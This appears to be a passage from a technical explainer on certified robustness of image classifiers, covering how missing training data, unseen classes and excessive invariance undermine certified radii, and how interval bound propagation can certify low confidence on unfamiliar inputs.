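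If a region with little data lies beyond the classes instead of between them, the radius grows as the data become sparser, as in the logistic example. Images have thousands of pixel values, so a new kind of image can be between the classes in some respects and beyond them in others. A user generally won't know which effect is stronger.

An unseen class is a different problem from sparse data. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a wolf, its label is certain to be wrong and deserves zero confidence, whatever the radius. The wolf may well be deep inside the region for "dog", because the features that separate dogs from cats also separate wolves from cats. More pictures of cats and dogs would not help, and could even make a Bayesian model more confident that the wolf is a dog by reducing the uncertainty in its weights.

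The radius can be large when the data lack an important feature, even if the training set is enormous. Suppose only a blood test that the hospital never records would show which patients have a disease, and 70% of patients have it whatever their recorded features are. The most accurate classifier then answers "ill" for everyone, so its robust radius is infinite, but it is right only 70% of the time. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't change that. A calibrated softmax score would be 70%, which matches the classifier's accuracy. If only 40% of patients at a second hospital have the disease, the same score would be too high there, and the radius would still be infinite.

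Hein and colleagues and Kristiadi and colleagues measured softmax scores, not certified radii, so their experiments support these conclusions about radii only indirectly. A direct test would vary the amount of training data for one kind of image. For example, a researcher could train the same smoothed network twice, once with all the available infrared pictures and once with 5% of them, then compare accuracy and certified radii on new infrared pictures. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, smaller radii would be a useful warning, but unchanged radii would give a user no sign of the shortage. Detavernier and De Bock varied the number of training examples in this way, but they measured robustness to changes in the model, not in the input.

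### Certificates on wrong labels

Ghiasi et al., and later Vo et al. in *Ghost Certificates*, altered inputs so that the inputs received certificates for the wrong classes. Even when the original input is labeled correctly, the certified radius can be so large that the true class changes within it, and the classifier then mislabels some of the inputs inside the radius.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. They looked for changes that people notice but that leave the classifier's prediction the same, the reverse of an ordinary attack. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and found the one closest to the test image. It then changed the test image towards that one, altering each pixel by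 at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit.

Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. This happened for 37% of the digits that the program altered and 88% of those altered by hand.

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the digits altered by the program and agreed with the human label on 63% of them. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60%.) On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The certificates were valid, but it was a mistake to assume that the true class, like the prediction, stays the same throughout the certified radius.

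Networks that resist attacks better tended to do worse on this test. On the program's successful alterations at 0.4, an undefended network's classifications matched people's 51% of the time, compared with 16% and 8% for the two networks designed to resist changes of this kind.

A gap in the training data makes these failures possible. Suppose two training images of different classes are a distance of 3 apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, their robust radii can't add up to more than 3, since otherwise some image between them would need both labels. Training examples therefore limit each other's radii, but only where there are examples. MNIST contains centred and straightened digits, and few that look halfway between a 3 and a 5, so nothing in the data stops the region classified as "3" from spreading over images that people would call a 5.

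If this explanation is right, more varied training images should make very large radii harder to achieve and bring the labels closer to human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues found both effects when they slightly rotated and shifted the training digits, so in this case missing data had made the classifier more robust and less often right. Even with the varied images, the networks trained to resist large changes agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

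The changes in this experiment were very large. Changing every pixel value of an MNIST digit by 0.4 moves it a Euclidean distance of 11.2, almost three times the largest radius that standard smoothing certifies at σ = 1.00. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image benchmark on which anyone had achieved robustness to such large changes. They also replaced the main object in two ImageNet photographs, a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, and these changes had Euclidean distances of 19 and 22. At the radii typically certified for photographs, excessive invariance should therefore be much rarer than errors due to missing data, except perhaps when the object is very small.

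### Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The certificates discussed so far guarantee that something stays high or stays the same. A certificate can also guarantee that a classifier's confidence stays low, which is what a user would want for a picture of a wolf. The bound must cover a neighbourhood of the picture, because a small change to the picture can raise the confidence. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with this kind of guarantee. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which isn't among the ten classes, they proved that no class could reach a softmax score of 22.7% as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.01.

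Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range.

1. Give each pixel value a range that covers all the allowed changes. If the values are 0.5 and 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, the ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4.
2. Compute a range for each unit in the next layer by combining the worst cases. If a unit adds twice the first value and subtracts the second, its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. A ReLU then raises any negative end of the range to zero.
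3. Repeat this through the network. At the end, compute the largest lead that each label's raw score could have over every other label's.
4. Convert the leads into a limit on the softmax score. If there are K classes and no label can lead any other by more than m, no label can score more than 1/(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m)).

With ten classes, a largest lead of 1 limits confidence to 23%, while a largest lead of 5 limits it only to 94%, which is nearly useless. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method assumes that every unit could reach its worst case at once. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the possible leads small on a large collection of unfamiliar images while still learning to classify the familiar ones.

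Unlike the earlier AUROC, the one used to evaluate this result is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher softmax score than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUROC uses the upper limit on each unfamiliar image's score instead of the actual score.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Largest change per pixel value | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
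| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |

The guarantee was almost perfect for distinguishing house numbers from photographs, but weak when unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones, as letters resemble digits. Although the network had never seen letters in training, its average score was 27% on unaltered letters, compared with 98% on digits. An ordinary network averaged 92% on the letters. But changes of 0.3 could probably turn some letters into digits. The bound is also loose, since actual attacks reduced the AUROC only to 0.538.

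On CIFAR-10, the network was right on 90.1% of the test images, the same as an ordinary network. Earlier networks that used the same interval method to certify labels were only 71.2% accurate on this benchmark. Certifying low confidence probably reduces accuracy less because the requirement applies only to unfamiliar images, so the network can still react strongly to small differences between familiar ones. However, the network was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the best method without a guarantee, which reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

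Meinke and Hein had earlier developed a guarantee that uses the training data more directly. As Bitterwolf and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how common inputs like the present one are among familiar and unfamiliar data, and builds this into the confidence. With K classes, the confidence is

P · s + (1 − P) / K,

where s is the softmax score and P is the estimated probability that the input is familiar. With ten classes, a softmax score of 99% and a P of 5%, the confidence is 14%. Far from the training data, P approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K, even if the softmax score is nearly 100%. The label and its certified radius can stay the same throughout.

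However, the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of P. Hein and colleagues note that density models for images sometimes treat clearly unfamiliar images as familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues add that Meinke and Hein's method can't give meaningful guarantees for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) breaks two published defences with better attacks, then builds a classifier that combines provable detection with high accuracy and provably avoids the growing overconfidence of ReLU networks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection for input changes of limited Euclidean size. Its method works with any network architecture and needs no additional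 training.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images requires examples of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in for everything the network might encounter. They removed the CIFAR images, but the remaining pictures still included some cats, dogs and other familiar objects. When they required guaranteed low confidence on every picture, the CIFAR-10 network also became less confident on familiar images, and its AUROC for unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.700. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, they exempted the 20% of pictures for which this guarantee was hardest to achieve.

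Training on a collection of images that stands in for unfamiliar inputs helps most with unseen classes. A general collection of photographs would probably include wolves, and training on it would lower the network's confidence in calling them dogs. A mole on dark skin is harder because it belongs to a known class and the classifier should learn to recognize it. If the engineer counts such pictures as unfamiliar, the classifier will send all these patients to a specialist. If the collection contains no such pictures, training won't lower the scores for them. An unrecorded blood test doesn't make a patient's other data look unusual, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs won't detect the omission.

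The certificate also applies only to inputs for which the program finds a low limit. If the limit for a new picture is 23%, the user knows that the network will be unsure about it even after small changes. With a limit of 99%, the user can't tell whether the picture is familiar or of a kind that nobody thought to include in the collection.
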